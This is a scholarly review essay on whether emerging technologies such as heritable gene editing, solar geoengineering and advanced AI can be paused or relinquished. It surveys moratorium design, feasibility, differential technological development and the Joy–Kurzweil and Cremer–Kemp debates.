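# Can Emerging Technologies Be Paused or Relinquished? The Scholarship on Moratoria and Its Gaps

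## What it means to pause, ban or relinquish a technology

Technological restraint covers delaying, not developing, not deploying or abandoning a technology that someone had reason to pursue. Scientists, campaigners and governments have proposed it for many emerging technologies, including gene editing of human embryos, climate engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals took effect quickly. In 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different species, and a year later they agreed to resume under strict guidelines. By contrast, in 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries to consider suspending climate engineering that might affect biodiversity. Josh Horton reports in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025) that no country had done so fifteen years later.

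Scholars disagree about whether restraint is possible once a technology promises wealth or military power to whoever goes ahead, partly because they define terms differently. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) criticize the confused definitions in both the academic literature and practice, citing a campaign group that used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably.

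### Relinquishment, bans and moratoria

Relinquishment is a decision to stop developing a technology or pursuing a line of research, with no plan to resume. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued for it in a 2000 essay, took as his model the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons. A ban is a prohibition with no built-in end. Tennessee, for example, bans outdoor solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. The United States ended its own weapons development, whereas Tennessee's legislators forbade other people to do something that, by Horton's account, nobody was doing, and the law has had little practical effect.

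Herzog and Parson define a moratorium as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". The word comes from Roman law, where it referred to an emperor's grant of extra time to pay a debt. A prohibition is a moratorium if it is provisional, even if no one has written down how it will end. Afterwards the activity may resume freely, resume under controls (as recombinant DNA research did) or become illegal.

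"Pause" is the everyday word for the same thing, and people use it mostly about AI. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

A proposal's label may not match its terms. In October 2025 another statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The prohibition would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, conditions that make it a moratorium. Conversely, in 2022 a group of academics proposed an international "non-use agreement" on solar geoengineering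 and left its duration open to later debate, but Horton classes it as a ban because they described no way of lifting it. He adds that the conditions for lifting a moratorium can be so demanding or so vague that nobody could ever meet them, as with germline gene therapy, the alteration of human DNA in ways that children inherit, where a moratorium in effect became a ban.

The umbrella term "restraint" also needs a boundary. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines it as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but his list of historical candidates is much wider. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of cost and worries about risk. They count as restraint whether or not anyone banned them. The list also includes the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for some five thousand years,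 until 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity. Nobody decided on that delay, so it is weak evidence about whether people can hold back from something they want.

### What a moratorium has to specify

Herzog and Parson name three basic things that anyone drafting a moratorium must settle: its scope, its actors and its termination conditions.

A moratorium's scope is the set of activities that must stop. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering and found that all of them covered large-scale deployment but differed on most other activities. The strictest would halt even the smallest field experiments, and some of the vaguer ones could be read as covering computer modelling. Several treated experiments differently if they aimed at an operational capability, but gave little guidance on how to identify that aim. The scope of the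 2023 AI letter was narrow by comparison. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it was not asking for a halt to all AI research and development, or to the use of systems already on the market.

The actors in a moratorium are those who adopt it and those it binds. They may be the same people, as with the biologists of 1974, or a government or funder may restrain others. A group that binds itself often has only moral persuasion to enforce the moratorium, whereas an outside authority may be able to use funding or the law. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter called on companies to pause voluntarily and on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the companies did not do so quickly.

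Termination conditions set out when the suspension ends. Herzog and Parson give examples of a duration ("after 10 years"), an external event (global average temperature rising by more than 2.5 degrees Celsius) and a decision rule (a majority vote at an annual meeting), and drafters can combine them. The eighteen scientists and ethicists who called in 2019 for a moratorium on heritable genome editing chose a period of around five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). The Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental body, recommended a moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering in 2023 with no end date, to last until there is enough scientific knowledge and an adequate governance framework.

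Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends a vague condition for ending a moratorium as about the best anyone could do, because nobody can codify the necessary knowledge in advance or predict how long it will take to acquire. Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* treats the same vagueness as a reason to have no moratorium at all. Governments that sincerely want good governance might still disagree about what it consists of, and the suspension would then continue by default. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a condition that tracks the real level of danger is generally hard to verify, while a date is easy to verify but has no necessary connection with danger. Finke also separates conditions that end an agreement from those that merely relax it, for instance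 by raising a cap on computing power. Past treaties offer little help, because none of the arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed has criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters mainly provided for a state that wants to leave before the goal is met.

Support for a proposal can depend on such details. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computers that might have experiences of their own, respondents considered a moratorium lasting until 2040. They were unsure what it would ban, whether it would in effect require a broader AI pause, and whether China would take part. Some also feared that a temporary measure would become permanent.

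### Research, development, deployment and use

The claim that a technology "cannot be stopped" may be true of one stage and false of another, so it is incomplete unless the stage is specified. Research means finding out how something works, and development means building a version that does the job. Deployment means putting that version into operation or on the market, and use is what people then do with it.

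*Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019) notes that the 2019 proposal covered implanting edited embryos and creating children from edited eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research. The impossibility of policing every molecular biology laboratory is therefore not an objection to it. Proposed limits on solar geoengineering also usually apply to deployment rather than research. The Just Security critics want research to proceed urgently and deployment to wait. The organisers of the University of Chicago workshop *A Moratorium for Solar Geoengineering* consider the governance problems of use different from those of research and more serious, although research has dominated the debate.

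According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), it is much easier to stop the development of AI than its use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Governments have a reasonable chance of finding the large clusters but would probably miss some of the small ones. The files that make up a model are also easy to copy, so a state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to a rival that no copy survived.

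The stages also affect one another. Research into more efficient methods reduces the computing power that training requires, so a limit on training alone would weaken over time. For this reason, Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes separate measures against chip production, training, research and the release of models. Someone could think that restricting chip production is practical, because chip factories are few, costly and fragile, and still think that trying to stop researchers from developing new ideas is hopeless.

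### What "feasible" means

*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, starts from the idea that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Something can be feasible but unlikely. *The feasibility issue*, by Southwood, gives the example of Australia, which could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly will not. Something can also be feasible but very expensive. Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan had earlier proposed a better test, under which something is feasible for a set of agents when they would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By that test, governments' current lack of desire to halt AI development does not show whether a halt is feasible.

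The test has a gap that matters for moratoria. Southwood imagines a champion swimmer who could easily rescue a drowning person but whose phobia of harmless jellyfish keeps him from ever trying. Many people would hesitate to call the rescue feasible. A government under heavy commercial or military pressure may be in a similar position. Groups add a further difficulty, because each member may be able to do its part even if they cannot act together.

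Here, a pause is feasible if it could be adopted, obeyed, verified and kept up long enough to serve its purpose.

Whether the relevant actors would adopt a pause depends on which facts one holds fixed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan for a halt that could last decades, concedes that leading states do not yet worry enough about superintelligence to agree to one. That is compatible with Carlsmith's view, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself.

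The Just Security critics fear that responsible states and scientists would sign a moratorium and comply with it, while reckless ones would refuse to sign or break their word. The moratorium would then restrain only those who would have acted responsibly without it.

Whether compliance with a pause could be checked is a separate question from whether the pause would be adopted, and the two can have different answers. Barnett argues that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any sustained restraint requires international verification. Barnett's main concern is whether governments that came to want restraint could still impose it. A government might come to want a pause only after compliance can no longer be checked.

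How long a pause must last to matter depends on its purpose. The biologists of 1974 needed about a year to agree on guidelines. For superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. Carlsmith is more willing to accept partial results and argues that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

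Answering these questions does not settle whether a pause would be a good idea. In *Compass points towards a socialist alternative*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright drew a similar distinction for social reforms in general, noting that not every desirable alternative is viable and not every viable one is achievable. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of his essay for an online forum, Maas says explicitly that his historical cases do not show that restraining AI is currently desirable, easy or wise.

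Critics of moratoria often question both their feasibility and their desirability. Two of the Just Security objections, that states would struggle to agree and that irresponsible ones would not obey, concern feasibility. The worry that a moratorium would discourage useful research concerns desirability. The objection that it would be difficult to unwind is that it could last too long. Desirability also affects feasibility, because governments that expect a pause to do harm have a reason not to adopt it. Carlsmith, who wants states to have the ability to restrain AI, worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian regimes an advantage. Any government that shares this worry will hesitate to sign.

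### Three positions

The main alternative to stopping a technology is differential technological development. Its advocates would speed up protective technologies and slow down hazardous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

Some scholars regard this as the only realistic course, because they think competition will eventually produce any technology that confers power, and that society can influence only the order in which such technologies arrive. Others, including Maas, reply that states and inventors have held back from promising technologies more often than the sceptics suppose, and that scholars were too quick to dismiss the possibility of stopping. Herzog and Parson conclude from twelve past moratoria that what a moratorium can achieve depends on its purpose, and on whether its scope, actors and termination conditions suit that purpose.

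## The case for steering technology rather than stopping it

People who would rather steer technology than stop it usually argue that nearly every important technical capability will eventually be developed if research continues, and that rivalry between states and between firms pushes even reluctant societies to adopt whatever confers power. If they are right, a society that refuses a dangerous technology mostly delays it. Most of the people who developed this position once worked at or alongside the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and several wrote together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

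### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Bostrom (2009) gave the first reason its standard form in *The Future of Humanity* and called it the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He offers this as a bolder version of the expectation that most such capabilities will arrive in the long run if technology keeps advancing on a broad front.

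Bostrom doubts that neglect can permanently prevent a capability, meaning something people can do, such as fly or cure a disease, because several different technologies may provide it. If funders ignore one line of research, either someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or general improvements in instruments and understanding eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives an example from AI. The key ideas for training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably have found the ideas soon even if they had not existed by then.

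Bostrom's conjecture concerns only which capabilities people will eventually have. It sets no date, and he allows that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others. Nor does he say that people will use them. A moratorium of ten or a hundred years is compatible with the conjecture, and so is giving up a particular technology for ever, if some other technology provides the same capability. The conjecture would be false if a civilisation went on doing science indefinitely and yet never acquired some important capability that was physically possible. Bostrom says this might happen because the capability was too difficult even for an endless effort, or because people never developed it, as in a successful relinquishment.

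Other writers often state the conjecture more loosely. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, extends it to every capability the laws of physics allow. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, paraphrases it as the view that somebody will eventually do whatever is doable, and explains why that cannot be literally true. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and materials are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting. He cares whether an advanced civilisation could acquire a significant capability if it, or some small group within it, wanted to. The claim that it could is weaker than Bostrom's and leaves room for lasting restraint wherever nobody wants the capability enough.

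The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Sandberg points to Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and to Charles Babbage, who conceived a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s that engineers had mostly built by 1991. Both examples are inventions that people eventually built, so they can't be used to estimate how many others were imagined and never built. Bostrom also sets no deadline, so no period of restraint, however long, could refute the conjecture. It may be a sensible assumption for thinking about the next ten thousand years, but it is of very little help in judging whether governments could hold back a technology for twenty years.

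### Military-economic adaptationism

The second reason concerns the mechanism that makes technologies hard to refuse. Dafoe set it out in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, under the name military-economic adaptationism. (By the time of the 2025 interview he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that an AI pause would bind.)

Dafoe starts from a dispute among scholars of technology. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology as a force with its own momentum that carries people along. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about. They found people arguing over rival designs and pursuing some that failed, and they concluded that nothing about the outcome was fixed in advance. Dafoe thinks each side described what its methods allowed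 it to see. He compares the constructivists to scientists who study ripples and explain them by the wind. Those scientists would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the whole sea rises and falls with the Moon, even if that colleague cannot yet explain why.

In Dafoe's explanation, a society can at first choose almost any way of life and almost any technology. But every way of life needs resources, and sooner or later the society has to compete for them with its neighbours, through trade or war. When one society adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others can either adopt the technology too or gradually lose resources to that society. Eventually all the societies that remain use the technology, including some that never wanted it. People made every decision along the way, but from a distance technology seems to have followed its own course. Dafoe accepts the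 old saying that technology merely opens a door and compels no one to enter, but he adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

The pressure can work without an actual war or bankruptcy, because governments and firms anticipate what will happen if they fall behind and adapt in advance.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 200 to 250 years. They restored a social order with the samurai at the top, brought the gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that the country lost the technology, but Japan did fall far behind Europe and America. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. He said he would return the next year with more ships.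 About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques.

Dafoe thinks competition determines outcomes only under certain conditions. The most prominent in the 2015 article is scale: his mechanism explains what happens to large populations over long periods, and the constructivists may be right about what happens in one laboratory or one decade. The steps of the mechanism also imply that the technology has to give its users a real advantage, and that some rival has to be able to press that advantage. The sea protected Japan for a long time, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he observes that politicians can still win support for almost any reform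 by saying that an adversary is getting ahead.

The Japanese case supports both sides, because competition eventually defeated a society's choice, but only after that choice had lasted about two centuries, far longer than most proposed moratoria. Dafoe looked for a case in which a community had resisted competitive pressure and then visibly lost to it, and he says that few others are as clear. This is partly because the same facts can fit rival explanations, a difficulty Dafoe acknowledges. When a government modernises its army without any immediate threat, an adaptationist can say that it anticipated one, while a constructivist can credit an ideology of national greatness. Dafoe's mechanism also does not show that restraint always fails. Holding back is a disadvantage only if somebody else goes ahead, so an agreement that every serious rival joined and kept would remove the pressure.

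### The cost of stopping everything

Bostrom's conjecture applies only while technological development continues, so the only sure way to escape it is to end that development. He considered this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an essay on the possibility that some future discovery will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. In his best-known example, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Sandberg remarks that we were lucky that real ones take rare substances and a lot of money to make, because nobody could have known beforehand that physics would turn out that way.

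Even so, Bostrom rejects a general halt. He uses "technology" broadly, to cover techniques and institutions as well as machines, so a halt would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere in the world, which he considers unrealistic. Even if it were possible, he argues, it would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The term covers both human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A civilisation that never invented anything again would, in his view, have suffered such a loss.

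This argument is strong against stopping everything for ever, but much weaker against stopping a particular technology. A moratorium on one technology forgoes the benefit that technology would have brought during the moratorium, which may be large or close to nothing. Bostrom says in the same essay that it can make sense to forgo especially dangerous lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to produce. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that scholars of existential risk dismissed stopping too quickly. Their objection therefore applies less to this passage than to the habit of treating it as settling the question.

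### Differential technological development

Bostrom had described his alternative in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, which argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, because the atmosphere can withstand a little smuggling, but a single breach could be fatal for others, such as self-replicating machines too small to see. People can still affect how fast technologies develop and in what order, so Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which gives priority to technologies that reduce the hazards of others. His main example was nanotechnology, for which he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons.

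Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, turned the idea into practical advice in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He suggested that research funders give extra weight to protective technologies when awarding grants, and that scientists do the same when choosing between promising projects.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), including Dafoe and Sandberg, brought the idea to innovation policy researchers, few of whom had been following debates about human extinction. The paper took clean energy as its model, because governments had promoted it early to limit the harm from fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues pointed out that most work on responsible innovation looks at technologies one at a time, and proposed looking at how a whole portfolio of them interacts. They describe the paper as, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the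 principle comprehensively, which would mean the idea went twenty years without one. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps the same categories.

The article distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. One kind, safety technologies, modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. The example is sobering because the armed forces resented the locks, delayed adopting them for years and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

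Defensive technologies protect people from a dangerous technology without changing it. Sandberg expects full-scale quantum computers to break much of the encryption that now protects private data, and the American National Security Agency, Google and others are developing encryption that such computers could not break. The new encryption has to be in place before those computers are built. The boundary between defensive and safety technologies is not always sharp. Sandberg counts the seat belt as defensive, while Dafoe calls it a safety technology.

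Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for electricity from coal. They give proponents their best evidence that deliberate acceleration works. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost nine-tenths. Early support paid for the first doublings, when solar power could not compete, and lower prices then attracted buyers on their own. Competition favored solar power once it became cheap, but it never favors a lock that soldiers find a nuisance. The pressures Dafoe describes would probably weaken any protection that puts its users at a disadvantage.

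Sandberg prefers speeding things up to slowing them down. He thinks that bans fail against technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted, and that offering new research money meets less political resistance than threatening to take money away. He also draws on the unilateralist's curse, an argument he developed with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas. Suppose, as an invented example, that an experiment would do more harm than good, and that each of twenty laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. Stopping the experiment requires every laboratory to judge correctly, so if they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With five laboratories it would be 23%.

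The same arithmetic favours protective projects. If each of twenty funders has only a 5% chance of seeing a project's value, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pay for it. This slightly overstates the prospects for acceleration, since one funder may not be enough. Sandberg discusses the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each probably sped up a technology by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because an arms race motivated both and each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. The calculation also understates the prospects for restraint, because it assumes that laboratories neither talk to one another nor answer to a common authority. Sandberg recommends pooling information and building better institutions for this reason.

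### Delay as one of the instruments

An example with invented numbers shows how delay and acceleration are related. A dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and the protection against it in year 15. The chance of catastrophe is 1% in each year that the danger exists without the protection, and zero otherwise. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for those five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the risk is about 4.9%. For a gap of *g* years, the risk is 1 − 0.99*ᵍ*.

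| What people do | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Unprotected years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Delay the danger by three years | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Advance the protection by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Both of these | Year 13 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Delay danger and protection by three years | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 | 4.9% |

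Delaying the danger has the same effect on the risk as developing the protection sooner. A moratorium is therefore one way to pursue differential technological development, and Sandbrink and colleagues list it as one, writing that it may help to "delay or halt risk-increasing technologies". Someone who accepts differential technological development has no reason to oppose a pause on principle. Their disagreement with those who favour stopping is about whether it is easier to hold a dangerous technology back for three years or to develop the protection three years sooner. The answer will differ from one technology to another, and neither the completion conjecture nor Bostrom's cost argument helps to find it.

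The last row shows a weakness of moratoria. If the same laboratories do both kinds of work, a pause that stops them delays the dangerous period without shortening it. Acceleration has a similar weakness. Dafoe and Wiblin discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about safety developed it, and it then helped turn language models into successful products. Critics can argue that it sped up the danger along with the protection. If both had arrived three years earlier in the illustration, in years 7 and 12, the unprotected period would still be five years.

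Dafoe also questions whether the safety researchers made much difference. Customers will not use AI systems that behave badly, so companies might have developed the same methods anyway, perhaps two years later. He still considers safety work a very good bet, and recommends choosing problems that companies would not otherwise solve in time. Even two years would matter, since in the illustration, having the protection that much earlier cuts the risk from 4.9% to about 3%.

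### Ranking technologies that do not exist yet

All of this assumes that someone can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones before they exist. Dafoe co-wrote the 2022 article but has serious doubts about this. He says that anyone who wants to steer must first identify two paths that are both open, which is hard because a person who reliably knew the next workable step in technology could make a fortune from it. They must then foresee where each path leads, including the technologies that follow from it and their indirect effects on society, and scholars of technology have found that people are bad at this.

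Sandberg supplies some of the best evidence against his own position. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has of recognising a military technology if Cold War military censors could not.

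Sandberg replies that the judgement is often unreliable but sometimes easy. Solar power is fairly obviously good on balance, and a new poison that persists in the environment for decades is fairly obviously bad. He thinks prediction works best when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one long before they could build it, because they knew how much more energy a nuclear reaction releases than a chemical one. The danger is similarly predictable in experiments that make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate. For example, the steady fall in the cost of reading DNA implies that people will find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private. When a technology spreads slowly, as the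 car did, people have time to observe its effects and respond. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer.

That last point is probably his strongest, because it removes much of the need for a ranking. A funder can support vaccines against a whole family of viruses without first deciding whether research on those viruses should continue, while an advocate of a moratorium has to decide that, at least provisionally. But a moratorium can begin on a suspicion and end if the suspicion proves wrong, so it requires less foresight than Dafoe's test of comparing two complete paths.

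Sandberg acknowledges that the reply works least well for general-purpose technologies such as AI, which can have many effects, both good and bad. He thinks people want AI too much to give it up and that the most plausible course is to develop ways of making it safe, preferably before very powerful systems arrive. He also reports an argument for developing AI quickly. A safe superintelligent AI might protect humanity from other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. If so, it should come before them, and each year without it prolongs exposure to those risks. On this argument, AI is a protective technology as well as a dangerous one, so the same principle supports both delaying it and a "cautious but speedy approach". Sandberg says that AI safety researchers still disagree about whether the argument is correct.

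## The case that stopping is possible and was dismissed too early

People have proposed halting parts of science for at least a century, and critics have often laughed at the idea without examining it. In September 1927 the Bishop of Ripon preached in Leeds, where the British Association for the Advancement of Science had just met. Time's *At Leeds* quoted him as suggesting that human happiness "would not necessarily be reduced" if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years and scientists turned their energy to helping people live together. According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he argued that people could not yet safely use the powers science gave them each year. He exempted physiological research. His proposal had a scope and a duration, but he didn't say who should adopt or enforce it.

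The Spectator respected the bishop's idea but called it "not very practical". The New York Times thought he could hardly have been serious, and the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said it reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going 40 miles an hour. Neither publication reported anyone explaining why the laboratories could not close.

The proposal won more attention a few years later. The historian Kevles, in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*, describes how preachers and journalists revived it early in the Depression, when many Americans suspected that machines destroyed more jobs than they created. In 1933 a committee appointed by President Hoover warned of serious trouble without "a speeding up of social invention or a slowing down of mechanical invention". This comes close to differential technological development, with better institutions providing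 the protection. Research did shrink in those years, but only because funding did. Congress cut the budgets of federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5%. People were still discussing the idea in 1946, when Mozley's letter to The Spectator, *Values in Education*, corrected an article that had credited it to the Bishop of Bradford.

### Joy's argument for relinquishment

The best-known modern case for stopping is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which argued for giving up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. Joy expected nanotechnology to produce machines the size of molecules. He was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had co-founded, and he insisted that he did not oppose technology.

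Self-replication alarmed Joy most. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a tiny machine might copy itself, so one laboratory accident could spread across the world. He also thought these technologies would be within reach of individuals. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new weapons to require only knowledge.

Joy then considered defences, including an immune system for the planet proposed by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might malfunction, as human immune systems do, and attack the living things it was meant to protect. He concluded that shields against any of the three technologies would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic choice he saw was to limit development of the most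 dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's argument depends most on the step about defences, because it rules out developing protection first, but he does little to support it. He discusses missile defence and Drexler's proposal, then extends the conclusion to genetic engineering and robotics. That conclusion plainly does not fit some defences, such as vaccines and air filters, which are much less dangerous than the diseases they protect against.

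Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. In his account, the United States realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so developing them would make the country less safe. This is an important exception to Dafoe's argument that competition forces societies to adopt whatever makes them stronger. When a weapon is hard to invent but easy to copy, the leading country's work helps arm its enemies, which gives it a selfish reason to stop.

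The precedent has limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The American weapons also belonged to a single government, which could close its programme by order, whereas Joy stressed that companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He accepted that commercial development would make relinquishment much harder to verify, because verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear inspectors could look for radioactivity from tests, and military nuclear work was reasonably separate from civilian work. For the new technologies, he foresaw inspections on an unprecedented scale that would intrude somewhat on privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations.

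Some of Joy's forecasts were wrong. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen. Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, calls Joy's understanding of the risks outdated in some ways but considers his underlying question important and neglected.

### Kurzweil's reply

One early response, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring earlier work and called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was more sympathetic. He had helped alert Joy to the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the dangers impossible. He accepted relinquishment "at the right level" but rejected giving up whole fields.

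Kurzweil's main reason was that technologies are entangled. Nanotechnology, for example, results from an industry-wide trend towards smaller components, and many separate projects contribute to it. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he added that giving it up would mean giving up essentially all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. He also thought that a country or company that stopped advancing would commit economic suicide, and that people with cancer would lose treatments. He warned that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

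Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had drafted a guideline that researchers should not build machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Another rule would require replicating machines to get their instructions from a secure central server rather than carry their own, so they could not multiply if the server stopped sending them. Kurzweil admitted that this second rule would not work for living things, which carry their instructions in their cells.

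Entanglement is a good argument against banning nanotechnology as a whole, but it is less clear that Joy wanted such a ban. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies and kinds of knowledge but never said where the boundary lay, so Kurzweil could fairly ask. Kurzweil described their disagreement as being about granularity.

His other arguments are weaker. Stopping is economic suicide only if competitors continue. He also warns that research driven underground would continue "unimpeded", which is plausible for work that needs one skilled person and a cheap laboratory but not for work that needs a factory. Where it is plausible, it counts against narrow rules too, since a terrorist will ignore the Foresight guideline. The advantage of a narrow rule is that responsible researchers can keep working on nearby problems, including defences.

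But narrow rules are harder to check. If a laboratory may build only replicators that depend on a server, inspectors have to confirm that nobody has copied the instructions into the machines. Under a ban on all replicators, finding one is enough to prove a violation. Joy's principle about verification implies that a narrower rule, though less burdensome, may be harder to enforce. Kurzweil's reply shows that relinquishment needs a precise scope, but not that the narrowest scope is the most workable.

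Kurzweil argued that defences can keep up, citing computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at much less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something deadly. However, engineers improved their defences against computer viruses by recovering from thousands of attacks, and people might not get a second attempt against a replicator that could destroy the living world.

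### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Two decades later, Cremer and Kemp (2021) raised Joy's complaint about neglect again in *Democratising Risk*, this time against the researchers who study human extinction. Both worked in that field, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which holds that humanity should above all protect its chance of reaching a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of happy people.

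Cremer and Kemp's argument about restraint starts from the field's own estimates, which attribute most of the danger to new technology. Toby Ord's best guess for the risk of extinction from natural hazards, such as asteroids, is at most 0.05% per century, while his estimate for existential catastrophe from all causes is one in six this century, more than 300 times higher. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities reliably. But their argument only requires that the people they criticise accept these estimates.

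We might then expect those people to look hard for ways to stop dangerous technologies, but Cremer and Kemp's next premise is that they rarely do. Their main example is Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest risk of the century and acknowledges that slowing its development could help, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium.

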